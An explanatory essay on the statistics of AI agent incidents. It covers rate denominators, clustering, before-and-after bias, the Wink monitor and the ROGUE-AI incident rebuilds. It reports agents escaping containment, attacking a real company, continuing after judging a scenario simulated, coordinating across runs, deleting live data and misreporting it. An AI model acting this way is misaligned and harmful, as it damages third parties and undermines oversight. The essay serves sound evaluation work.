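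Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar objection to treating the summer's incidents as one phenomenon. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he pointed out that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic's had an accidental connection and AISI's had a deliberate one. The common factor, in his view, was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

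### What "could have obtained internet access" means

The biggest difference may be in Anthropic's denominator. AISI gave all its agents an open connection so that they could download tools. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which the company believed a model could have obtained access. These could include runs in which the model never looked for a connection, or solved its task before it had any reason to.

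Suppose the hazard is an open connection and a task that the agent can't solve by the intended route. Anthropic did not publish how many runs met this description. If 14,000 did, the conditional failure rate was about 0.04%; if only 73 did, it was 8.2%, the same as AISI's overall rate. The July disclosure is consistent with either number, so the whole 1,900-fold gap could come from how many uneventful runs each organisation included.

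The set of 141,006 runs was also incomplete. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed the transcripts (written records) of some other runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This raised the count to four incidents and seven runs. Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks, and METR's remit includes the fourth incident.

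A valid denominator contains all the runs that would have entered the numerator if they had failed, and no others. An updated rate of 7 in 141,006, or 5 per 100,000, would be invalid because the seventh run came from outside the 141,006. To count that run, the denominator would also have to include the other runs in the set where Anthropic found it.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which leaves open how many milder ones there were. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 per 100 million. This apparent rate is about 1/2,900 of the July figure, even though the number of known failures had risen by one.

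The rate calculated over all 481 million transcripts is not very meaningful as a failure rate. The wider search included training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It also included the logs of subagents, which are helper agents that carry out part of a larger task, so a single run could have produced several transcripts. The search was valuable as a check for missed incidents, but its size reflects the effort involved more than the level of risk.

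Complete counts are rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could search on this scale. Before July, Anthropic itself generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished.

### Counting actions, runs and incidents

AISI's result can be reported as 19 actions, 10 runs or the single security incident that AISI declared. Nineteen actions in 122 runs is about 16 per 100 runs, which a reader could mistake for 16% of runs going wrong. The actual share is about 8% (10 of 122), because some runs contained several actions.

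Counting incidents instead of runs also shrinks the gap with Anthropic from about 1,900-fold to about 385-fold. One incident in 122 runs is 0.8%, while three in 141,006 is 0.002%.

The number of actions is the easiest to inflate, because it depends on where one action is judged to end and the next to begin. An agent that creates a false identity and sends three messages under it could be counted as taking one, two or four unsanctioned actions. Reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a run contained any unsanctioned action.

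Dividing actions by runs also mixes two units. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a security vendor's account, puts the 122 runs at more than 212,000 messages, or over 1,700 per run. On that basis, AISI recorded about 9 unsanctioned actions per 100,000 messages. Anthropic's 4 per 100,000 is a rate per run, so the two figures are not directly comparable, even though they look close.

Both organisations' agents worked for many hours. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report covering 34.5 hours of one run. Anthropic says its seven failing runs each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before turning to a real company with a similar name. If Anthropic had limited runs to 1,000 actions, this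 one would have counted as uneventful.

It also shows the limits of the formula for run length, which assumes that every action carries the same risk. An agent may become more likely to break the rules once it has run out of permitted options. An hourly rate measured on short runs would then underestimate the risk in long ones.

### Why ten failures may not be ten observations

Rates are easiest to interpret when runs are independent of each other. Runs that share a scenario, a model or a faulty setting are not independent, and statisticians call a group of such runs a cluster.

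Four of the six runs in Anthropic's July count came from one scenario, in which the evaluation's designers had given a fictional company a name that matched a real company's web address. In all four, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. These runs show that the mistake was repeatable, but they are close to a single observation of how often evaluation designers create such a scenario. Anthropic did not say how many times it had run the scenario, so we can't tell whether it nearly always led to an attack, as four in four runs would suggest, or rarely did, as four in 400 would.

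A standard formula from survey research estimates how much information clustering removes:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. It is 0 if runs in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always end the same way. AISI used two simulated networks. If it had divided the 122 runs evenly between them, m would be 61. If ρ were 0.1, a value invented for this example, the 122 runs would carry as much information as about 17 independent runs. If ρ were 1, they would carry as much as two. In either case, a confidence interval that treats them as 122 independent runs would be too narrow.

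The formula accounts for similarity between runs, but some of these runs may also have influenced each other. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Some of the 10 failing runs might not have failed without the earlier ones, which affects both the 21% for Mythos 5 and the overall rate.

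Anthropic's four runs against the same company may have had a milder version of this problem. The model came across user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. Evaluators normally prevent such contact by resetting the test environment before each run, but they can't reset a real company's website.

AISI warned that it had seen few events, under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) followed up with simulated tests on a wider range of scenarios.

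### Comparing Anthropic's three models

The three incidents in Anthropic's July disclosure appear to show progress from older to newer models. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

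Anthropic warned against relying on this pattern. The incidents were not part of a controlled comparison, and the company said it would need more tests to be confident that newer models behave better. Each model also appeared in a different scenario, so nobody can tell whether the model or the scenario made the difference. The disclosure doesn't give the number of runs per model, so readers can't tell which model failed most often.

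Later work supported the warning. When Anthropic restarted the internal model from the point where it had originally stopped, the model backed away in only about 5.5% of the repeats. The company concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

### Which denominator fits which question

To calculate the deployment rate, a company should divide the number of incidents by all production runs in a comparable recent period, including the great majority that never access a live database. If a new version has made runs longer or shorter, runs are no longer a stable unit, and the company should instead divide by monthly users or by a fixed amount of completed work.

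The denominator of the conditional failure rate is the number of runs that met the hazard. The company has to identify these runs the same way whether or not they failed. Investigators read failed runs closely and usually find the hazard, but they may overlook it in uneventful runs, which would make the rate too high. The company should also state how many different scenarios the runs came from, because a thousand repeats of one task provide little evidence about other tasks.

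To judge a safeguard, an experimenter should use all the runs started in each condition, with and without the safeguard, as the denominator. Counting only the runs that reach the hazard would miss the benefit of safeguards that keep agents away from the hazard, such as Replit's separate databases.

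## Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The team with 20 clean runs knows only that its old agent deleted live data three times. The team noticed those runs only because they failed.

### Failure by construction

An incident catalogue includes only runs that failed, so its failure rate is 100% whatever the agent's true rate was. Almost any later test will give a lower rate, even if the agent has not changed.

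The widely used agent deletes data in 2% of the runs where it can reach a live database, and six of its deletions have been published. Suppose its developer installs a useless safeguard and gives the agent the same six tasks again, once each. If each rerun carries the average 2% risk, there is an 89% chance that none ends in a deletion, in which case the developer can report that failures fell from six in six runs to none in six. The six tasks may well be riskier than average, since the agent failed them once. But even at ten times the average risk, the developer should expect only 1.2 deletions in the six reruns, which would look like an 80% improvement.

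Few people would actually divide six by six and publish the result. The usual version of the mistake is vaguer: the agent used to delete databases, and now it doesn't. That is what the team with 20 clean runs is claiming. If the conditional failure rate is 5% and the safeguard does nothing, the chance of 20 clean runs is

(1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 0.36

So the team would see this result 36% of the time even if the safeguard did nothing. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent could reach a live database in each one.

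The clean runs are still weak evidence for the safeguard, but they fall well short of showing that the problem is solved. A perfect safeguard would produce them every time, so they are 2.8 times as likely with a perfect safeguard as with a useless one. Someone who considered only these two possibilities, and initially thought them equally likely, should now give the perfect safeguard a 74% chance.

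A control group that ran the same 20 tasks without the safeguard would remove the bias from the comparison, but the result probably wouldn't be conclusive, because 20 runs are too few for a failure this rare. Even without the safeguard, the agent would have a 36% chance of finishing all 20 tasks without a deletion.

### Regression to the mean

Teams often install safeguards after a bad month, and a bad month is partly bad luck. Suppose 1,000 teams use the same agent, each averages one incident a month, and the incidents occur at random and independently. The number in any month then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of this kind. The probability of exactly k incidents is

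P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average, here 1. With no change to the agent, the teams' results over two months would look like this:

| Incidents this month | Teams | Average this month | Average next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 368 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 184 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 80 | 3.3 | 1 |

The 80 teams in the bottom row are the most likely to buy a safeguard. Their average falls from 3.3 incidents to 1, a drop of 70%, whether or not they buy one. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A group picked for extreme results will usually be closer to the average when someone measures it again. The same effect raises the average for the 368 teams without an incident from 0 to 1, so someone studying only those teams would conclude that the agent had become worse.

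The example exaggerates the effect by making all the teams identical. Suppose instead that half of them average 0.5 incidents a month and the other half 1.5. Teams with three or more incidents in the first month then average 3.4 that month and 1.4 the next, a fall of about 59%. The fall is smaller because teams with high counts are now more likely to be those with the higher average.

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the teams in one period and measuring their baseline in another. If it picks teams by their January counts, measures their baseline in February and installs a useless safeguard in March, the count will average 1 both before and after. It could also install the safeguard for 40 of the 80 teams, chosen at random. The average would fall to 1 in both halves, so comparing them would correctly show no effect.

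Medical researchers select patients in a similar way when they test a new therapy on those for whom the standard one has already failed. Colditz (1988) measured the gain from new therapies as the chance that a patient would do better on the new therapy than on the standard one, with 0.5 meaning no difference. The average was 0.62 in randomised medical trials and 0.94 in trials that gave the new therapy to patients after the standard one had failed. Regression to the mean may not explain the whole gap, but the standard therapy had little chance of appearing effective in patients selected because it had failed.

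### What else changes between the incident and the test

Even without the selection problem, the old agent in production and the new one in the laboratory would differ in more than the safeguard. The table gives the most likely effect of each difference on the safeguard's apparent benefit, though most of these effects have exceptions.

| What changes | Typical difference in the test | Apparent benefit |
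|---|---|---|
| Model version | Newer model | Too large if the new model is better at this task, too small if it is worse |
| Prompt | Shorter and clearer | Too large |
| Tools | Throwaway data, fewer permissions | Too large |
| Task mix | Tasks chosen because they are dangerous | Too small |
| Monitoring | Testers see every action | Too small |
| Awareness of the test | The model may recognise it | Usually too large |

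Replacing the model can make some failures rarer and others more common. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) used automated detectors to look for misbehaviour by coding agents at Meta. Agents failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Infinite loops, in which an agent repeats the same steps without progress, occurred in 2.2% of runs with Sonnet and 3.6% with Opus. If Meta had introduced a useless safeguard at the same time as it switched from Sonnet to Opus, the safeguard would have seemed to cut failures to follow instructions by 29% and increase loops by 65%. The change of model may not explain all of these differences, because Nanda and colleagues do not say that Meta assigned the two models to developers at random.

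Prompts in production can be long and contradictory, and harmful behavior may start late in a run, as it did when Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. A test that stops before that point will make almost any safeguard look effective.

Test environments usually make failures less likely or less harmful, but they can also provoke them. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Meta's recommendation system, which is ordinary server software, not an AI agent. Its engineers test a change by replaying recorded user requests to the old and new versions. One service had a defect that caused a crash only if a request timed out while a particular background task was running. This rarely happened in ordinary traffic, but replay altered the load and timing, so the same kinds of request triggered the defect repeatedly. Comparing crashes during replay with crashes in production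 would have made a harmless change look dangerous. Comparing the old and new versions under replay would have avoided this error, because both received the same requests.

The choice of tasks can hide a real benefit. Suppose a safeguard halves the widely used agent's conditional failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and the developer tests it with a live database within reach in every run. The improved agent would appear to fail 50 times as often as before, because the deployment rate was only 0.02%. Better monitoring can also hide a benefit. If the developer halved the deployment rate to 0.01% and a test on ordinary tasks caught every deletion, the measured rate would be 17 times the 0.0006% estimated from published reports.

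A safeguard can also look harmful if the riskiest users get it first. A company might start with customers who connect the agent to their most valuable databases. Even if the safeguard prevented half of their incidents, those customers could still have more than the rest.

A model that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be in production, which would make the safeguard look more effective than it is. It may also be less careful, as when Mythos 5 continued an attack after deciding that it was in a simulation.

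These biases do not reliably cancel out, so the team with the 20 clean runs cannot tell whether its comparison makes the safeguard look better or worse than it is.

### The Kubernetes retrieval study

A controlled test of Emily, an agent that repairs computer systems, shows how large a misleading benefit can be (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026, *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*). Emily had spent six months looking after a production system that ran on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of computers called a cluster. Before Emily acts on a new fault, a search tool finds the most similar written accounts of earlier faults and adds them to the agent's prompt, a process called *retrieval*.

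An earlier analysis attributed a 19% improvement to retrieval. Using a month of production runs, it compared incidents where Emily had retrieved relevant accounts with incidents where it had not. But relevant accounts existed only if Emily had already solved a similar problem, so the analysis was comparing familiar incidents with new ones, which were harder for Emily.

Invented numbers show how this could produce the whole gain. Suppose Emily resolved 80% of familiar incidents and 61% of new ones, with or without retrieval. The analysis would then have shown a gain of 19 percentage points from a search tool that made no difference. Collecting both groups in the same month did not prevent the error, because the agent's own history determined which group each incident fell into.

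For the controlled test, Odmark and colleagues deliberately created three kinds of fault, choosing ones for which Emily had relatively many earlier accounts. They ran each fault 20 times with retrieval and 20 times without, 120 runs in total. To turn retrieval off, they replaced the component that measures similarity with one that produced meaningless results, and a filter then discarded them all. Emily saw no earlier accounts in these runs, but the faults and everything else stayed the same.

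Each run received a score between 0 and 1. Emily could earn 0.2 for noticing the fault, 0.3 for diagnosing it, 0.3 for fixing it and 0.2 for breaking nothing else. The average scores were as follows, with differences calculated before rounding:

| Fault | With retrieval | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password file with a missing entry | 0.863 | 0.805 | +0.058 |
| Processor limit set too low | 0.682 | 0.592 | +0.091 |
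| Faulty check of whether a program is ready | 0.858 | 0.889 | −0.032 |
| All three | 0.801 | 0.762 | +0.039 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The pooled gain of 3.9 percentage points is not, but the published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +10 points, so retrieval may still help somewhat. The paper does not specify whether the original 19% gain was in percentage points or relative to the score without retrieval. A relative gain of 19% on a score of 0.762 would be about 14 points, so both readings lie outside the interval.

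Selection may not explain the entire gap between the two results. The 19% came from production incidents and the 3.9 points from three staged faults, so the kinds of fault differed as well as the method. The effect of retrieval varied from fault to fault, so an average over all faults depends heavily on which ones the researchers include. In a further experiment with 360 runs, retrieval raised the score for the missing entry by 8 to 11 points, regardless of how many earlier accounts the search tool could draw on. For the low processor limit, retrieval lowered the average score slightly, though not significantly. Most of the similar-looking accounts concerned memory limits, and Emily tended to apply the memory fix to a processor problem.

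Regression to the mean also appeared within the study's controlled experiment. With three runs per group, retrieval seemed to add 0.41 to the score for a program that had been scaled down to zero running copies. With 40 runs per group, the difference was 0.003. The three early runs without retrieval had happened to run out of time. For the processor limit, the estimated effect fell from +0.17 with three runs per group to +0.091 with 20 and −0.031 with 40. A researcher who published the most striking early results would have reported effects that disappeared on repetition.

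All these results come from one agent on single clusters, and Odmark and colleagues expect other agents to produce different numbers. They also say that almost all observational claims in the literature on such agents are biased in this way. One case is not enough evidence for that, but the same selection could arise with any agent that draws on its own past successes.

### Wink's randomised comparison

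Meta had enough users to randomise live traffic. Its Wink system uses a language model to check coding agents while they work. If the model finds that an agent is departing from its instructions, getting stuck in a loop or repeatedly misusing its tools, Wink inserts a corrective message that the user does not see.

Wink looks extremely effective when judged without a control group. A second language model read up to 15 further steps of each of the 5,194 runs that received a single correction, and judged that the agent had recovered in 91% of them. In a manual check of some tens of runs, about 86% of those the model had labelled as recovered had actually recovered.

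The bigger problem is that the detector had judged every one of these runs to have gone wrong when Wink stepped in, and some agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues noticed cases in which a correction arrived after the agent had already got back on track. Counting only runs with one correction also favours Wink, because a failed correction is likely to be followed by another, which moves the run into a different group. The recovery rate was 79% in the 5,360 runs with several corrections.

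To measure the effect of Wink's corrections, the researchers ran the detector on a random share of traffic without sending any. The detector found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks in this group and in 15.14% where Wink also sent corrections, which is 3.5 percentage points, or about 19%, lower. Both groups worked over the same period with the same detector, and random assignment made their tasks alike on average. This makes the 18.61% a measured baseline, which incident reports cannot supply.

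In data that Meta had collected over five weeks before it introduced Wink, the detectors flagged 29% of runs. That figure isn't comparable with the 15.14%, which is a share of checks, because there were more than five checks per run. Using the older data as the baseline would have given a very different and misleading answer, suggesting that Wink had nearly halved misbehaviour.

Counting checks also makes the randomised result look more certain than it is. There were 3,864 checks in 711 runs without corrections and 4,168 checks in 759 runs with them. The published p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if Wink had no effect, is 0.00003. The calculation assumes the checks are independent, but an agent stuck in a loop may fail several in a row. Corrected with the previous section's formula for clustered runs, the p-value would be about 0.02 if the correlation between checks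 in the same run were 0.5, and about 0.08 if checks in the same run always agreed, so the evidence still favours Wink, but less strongly.

A lower share of failed checks could also mean either that fewer runs go wrong or that the ones that do recover faster. Wink adds its corrections to the transcript, so the detector's input differs slightly between the two groups, which could affect its results.

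A separate 15-day experiment split Meta's live traffic in half and measured outcomes that did not depend on the detector. Tool calls failed 5.29% of the time without Wink and 5.07% with it, a relative reduction of 4.2%. Engineers also intervened 4.2% less often per session. These gains are modest, and their size could not have been predicted from the 91% recovery rate. They also come from only one company's tools and developers.

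### Historical controls in medicine

A *historical control* is a comparison group observed earlier, under conditions the experimenter did not set. An incident baseline is a poor historical control because it usually leaves out everyone who had no problem. Medical historical controls are normally better, since they include both patients who recovered and those who did not. Even so, comparisons with them have often favoured new treatments.

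Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982), in *Randomized Versus Historical Controls*, compared randomised trials of six therapies with trials of the same therapies that used historical controls. The therapy came out better than the alternative in 44 of the 56 trials with historical controls (79%), but in only 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%). Treated patients did about equally well in both designs. The results differed because the historical controls did worse than the randomised controls.

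A small trial can miss a real benefit, so the 20% figure does not mean that the other randomised trials proved the therapies useless. But the size of the trials would not explain why the control groups differed so consistently.

Patients treated in the past can do worse than current patients for many reasons unrelated to the new therapy. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* (1978) gives the example of patients who come to a hospital earlier in their illness than their predecessors did and would therefore do better on any treatment. Researchers can match old and new patients on the factors they know about, but they keep discovering new ones. Similarly, AI developers can match the model and the prompt and still not know that users have learned to keep the agent away from important files.

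More recent evidence from childhood cancer trials supports this. When researchers plan a randomised trial, they estimate from earlier data how the control patients will do. Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, used those estimates to work out how large the benefit of new treatments would have looked with historical controls. The average benefit was 3.2% against the real control groups and 7.0%, more than twice as large, against the expected outcomes.

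Other comparisons have found less difference between designs. *How study design affects outcomes in comparisons of therapy. I* (Colditz, Miller and Mosteller, 1989) examined a sample of 113 medical reports published in 1980 and found similar average gains across most designs. The exception was non-randomised trials in which patients received one treatment after the other, which significantly favoured the new therapy. *In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox* (Howick and Mebius, 2014) discusses a 2011 review that found no significant average difference between adequately and inadequately randomised trials. That review compared better and worse randomisation, so it is weak evidence about historical controls. Together, these studies suggest that a lack of randomisation does not always inflate a result. The inflation is clearest in the before-and-after design, which most resembles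 an incident baseline.

### When a historical control is defensible

Doctors could see that insulin worked without a randomised trial. In January 1922, they gave an extract of it to Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old with type 1 diabetes, and he survived. Six more patients responded well the following month. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials for assessing efficacy* uses this case to argue that randomisation matters less when researchers know more about what would have happened without the treatment. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (Peto, Pike and colleagues, 1976) strongly supports randomisation in general, but also accepts that historical controls may be enough if a treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died.

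The FDA applies similar reasoning. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) lists 45 approvals between 2000 and 2019, in selected fields outside cancer, that relied on comparison groups from outside the trial. In 39 of them, the main outcome was objective, such as survival or a laboratory measurement. One was Zolgensma, a gene therapy for babies with a severe muscle-wasting disease. Without treatment, these babies die or need permanent ventilation by the age of two. In the comparison reported for the approval, 90% of treated babies were alive without ventilation, compared with 25% of 23 untreated babies from earlier records.

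The review includes only approved drugs, so it cannot show how often the FDA rejected such evidence. Several of its authors also worked for drug companies, and they argue for wider acceptance of historical data.

The case of Defitelio, a drug for a liver complication of stem-cell transplants, shows how much can depend on the choice of historical patients. The drug's maker began with 6,867 past patients and narrowed them to 123. An early analysis found that more of these patients had survived than the medical literature suggested, which raised concerns about bias. Another round of selection left 32. Survival was 25% in this final group and between 38% and 45% in treated patients. Independent reviewers who did not know the outcomes made the selection, and other data supported the drug. But the last round took place after someone had seen the early survival result.

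In 1976, the statistician Stuart Pocock set out six conditions for using historical controls. Jahanshahi and colleagues point out that he intended them for adding earlier patients to a trial's existing randomised control group. The FDA has nevertheless used them to judge trials without such a group. When the maker of the epilepsy drug Lamictal XR proposed to compare 223 patients with the control groups of eight earlier trials, FDA staff went through Pocock's conditions, and an advisory committee accepted the comparison by 14 votes to 0.

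Reported AI incidents meet few of these conditions:

| Pocock's condition for the earlier group | Typical incident baseline |
|---|---|
| It received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same as the current controls | Reports may omit the model version or get it wrong |
| It came from a recent study with the same entry requirements | A run enters only if it fails |
| Researchers assessed outcomes in the same way | Victims or journalists judge the incidents, and testers judge the new runs |
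| Its patients had similar characteristics | Nobody knows the mix of tasks and users |
| The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators | True only if a company uses its own incidents |
| There is no other reason to expect different results | Selection on failure is such a reason |

A company could avoid most of the problems with before-and-after comparisons by using its own complete logs. It would need all the runs from a recent period, including those without failures, and they would have to involve the same model, similar tasks and the same method of detecting failures as the runs with the safeguard. It would also have to choose the period before looking at the failure rates, to avoid starting from an unusually bad month. Even then, changes in the tasks users give the agent could be mistaken for an effect of the safeguard.

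For a before-and-after comparison to be reliable, the effect would also have to be large compared with other changes between the two periods. Suppose an agent had deleted a table in 58 of the last 60 runs of a nightly job, and in none of the 60 runs after the company removed its permission to delete tables. The company would hardly need a randomised experiment to know that the change had worked. But most serious failures occur in a small share of runs, and an ordinary shift in tasks could easily double or halve that share.

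If historical data fall short of this standard, a developer may still combine them with a small control group to reduce the number of test runs. This can help when the old and new controls agree, but when they differ it can bias the estimate and make a useless safeguard more likely to pass. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* (2021) describes the same risk in clinical trials.

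Peto, Pike and colleagues recommended another use for past results, as a check on a randomised trial. They argued that if the control patients did much worse than earlier patients had, a significant benefit is probably due to chance. An AI developer can apply the same check. If the agent without the safeguard fails far more often in a test than expected from complete production logs of similar tasks, the developer should check whether the control group had bad luck or the test was unusual before crediting the safeguard with the difference.

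## Rebuilding an incident with a matched control

Meta could measure Wink's effect because it had live traffic to divide at random. A researcher who has only a published account of a failure has no such traffic, but may be able to rebuild the incident. In their ROGUE-AI project, Wang and colleagues rebuild each incident offline in two versions, one with the suspected cause and a *matched control* that is identical except that the suspected cause is absent.

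### From a report to a testable claim

Wang and colleagues break each report into five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard, an action and a harm. In the Replit case, the task is to fix a bug in a small application, and the environment is a code repository during a freeze. The hazard is a test suite that uses the production database, the action is running the tests, and the harm is the loss of live records. The claim is that an agent given this task loses the records more often when the tests use the production database than when they don't.

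For a given model, the size of the effect is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The first term is the conditional failure rate. The notation do(H) means that the experimenter put the hazard in place, instead of looking for runs that already had it. In production, teams that let their tests touch live data may also write vaguer instructions, and a comparison of their runs with other teams' runs would mix the two causes. If an agent loses records in 40% of runs with the hazard and 1% of runs without it, τ is 39 percentage points.

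The second term is there because some tasks are dangerous with or without the suspected cause. Agents caused harm in the controls for six of the rebuilt incidents, mostly in two that involved shopping. Without a control, a researcher would also have attributed that harm to the hazard.

A rebuild has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | In the Replit rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some behaviour causes the harm in the incident condition | A scripted agent that acts recklessly wipes the live records |
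| Harm needs the hazard | No behaviour causes the harm in the control | The reckless script leaves the live records intact |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | The tests use the production database in one version and a temporary one in the other |
| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, with no more pressure than in the report | Programmers normally run the tests to check a repair |
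| Fidelity to the report | Every detail comes from the report or its main sources, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | The code freeze and the shared database come from accounts of the incident |

If the hazard is reachable, the harm can't occur without it, and nothing else differs between the rebuild and its matched control, then the difference between their harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that rebuild. Whether the estimate also applies to the original incident depends on whether the path to the hazard is natural and how closely the rebuild follows the incident report.

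### The Replit deletion

Running the tests wipes the live records in the incident condition but is harmless in the control, where the tests create their tables in a temporary database. The agent in the control still has a bug to fix and tests to run. A control with no tests would have been worse, because it would have removed the agent's reason to act as well as the danger to the records.

After each run, a script checks whether the live records still exist. The agent's own account doesn't count, since Replit's agent had misreported its actions.

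In tests of five current models, the models wiped the records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. This is good evidence that a shared database can lead a model to delete records during a routine repair.

The pooled figure hides large differences between the models, however. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in its six main runs or in 60 repeats. In a partial breakdown of the other models, GPT-5.6-sol wiped nothing in three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three. So most of the deletions probably came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A developer who tested a safeguard on GPT-5.6-luna against a 50% baseline would credit it with a large benefit even if it did nothing.

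Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside their makers' coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Neither model deleted anything in three runs, and both asked for permission because of the code freeze.

The rebuild cannot show what happened at Replit. Wang and colleagues did not have the company's logs, and they reconstruct the mechanism when a report leaves it out. In their version, the agent loses the data as a side effect of running tests, which may not be how Replit's agent lost it.

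### The full experiment

Wang and colleagues sorted the 199 incidents that met their criteria for rebuilding into 38 classes by where the agent worked and why its action caused harm. They used a fixed rule to pick the one or two best-documented incidents in each class and later added others. This produced 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each of the five models ran three times in every condition.

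| Model | Runs with harm, hazard present | Runs with harm, controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

The percentages are rounded. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and 1 of 549 control runs. Since the controls used the same tasks, the hazards must account for nearly all the harm.

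The averages depend heavily on the choice of incidents. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. One replication recreates a case from September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals. The models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs with the hazard and in none of 30 control runs. Twelve replications of prompt injections that researchers had demonstrated on real products led to harm in only 2 of 180 runs. If Wang and colleagues had included more of these demonstrations, all five models would have looked safer.

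To judge each replication, they combined the five models' runs and applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the hazard has no effect. They then corrected the results for having tested many replications at once. The replications fell into four groups:

- 32 were "supported", meaning that harm was significantly more common with the hazard.
- 23 were "suggestive", meaning that harm occurred with the hazard but the difference was not significant.
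- 51 were "not reproduced", because no run with the hazard caused harm.
- 2 caused harm but had no control.

A result that is only suggestive can easily reflect a real effect. With 15 runs in each condition, three harmful runs against none would happen by chance 11% of the time. Four against none would be barely significant before the correction and not significant after it.

The 51 failures to reproduce are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Fifteen harmless runs are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 20% at 95% confidence. For a single model with three harmless runs, the upper bound is 56%.

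Wang and colleagues got clearer results by repeating 15 of the replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. In 12 of the 15, the model caused harm either never or in at least 90% of runs. But a replication about unapproved edits to a wiki went from 1 harmful run in 3 to 12 in 30, and one about leaked account balances went from 3 in 3 to 20 in 30. The model caused no harm in 600 repeated runs of the controls.

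In five of the supported results, the control differed from the incident condition in ways besides the hazard, and those differences may explain part of the effect. In two, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm, and the result reflects the server's behavior more than the model's.

### How the total reached 89%

Wang and colleagues report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 replications. This percentage counts replications in which any model caused harm at least once, and current models account for only part of it:

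| Source of the harm | Replications | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Five current models, main runs | 57 | 57 (53%) |
| Older or weaker models, same test | 23 | 80 (74%) |
| Further runs after changes to the test | 16 | 96 (89%) |

The 57 in the first row include the suggestive results and the two without a control. The 32 supported replications are 30% of the total.

One harmful run is an easy threshold to meet. An agent with a 5% chance of causing harm in each run has a 54% chance of causing harm at least once in 15 runs. So the 89% figure is better evidence of whether an incident can still happen to some agent than of how often it happens.

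The 23 replications in the second row show that the tests work and that the reported mistakes can happen. But they are closer to good news for a company about to release a current model, because its competitors' current models did not make those mistakes.

The 16 in the last row came from a repair process. When no model caused harm, AI agents read the transcripts and looked for faults in the test. They could give the tested agent more turns, remove something that was not in the report, or restore a detail that was. In four cases, for example, the first version of the test lacked the original product's automatic image display, which had let an attacker extract data without a click.

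Such repairs are reasonable, and the controls received the same changes, so the comparison within each replication remains fair. But the process inflates the count of successes, because Wang and colleagues kept altering the tests that had produced no harm until harm appeared or they ran out of permissible changes. They also checked the tests that had produced harm for faults, but did not keep altering those until the harm went away.

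However, many of the 51 initial failures probably were not fair tests of current models. Wang and colleagues instructed a cheap model to behave recklessly and checked whether it could cause the harm. If even a reckless agent does no harm in a test, a careful agent's clean record on the same test is weak evidence that it is safe. The check raised a warning for 44 of the 51 failures, compared with 6 of the 55 supported or suggestive replications.

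Twelve replications never produced harm. Seven of them concerned destructive commands or cloud systems, and their reports described the final command but little of what led to it. The missing context may have made the agent act, so the failure to reproduce harm doesn't show that the reports were false.

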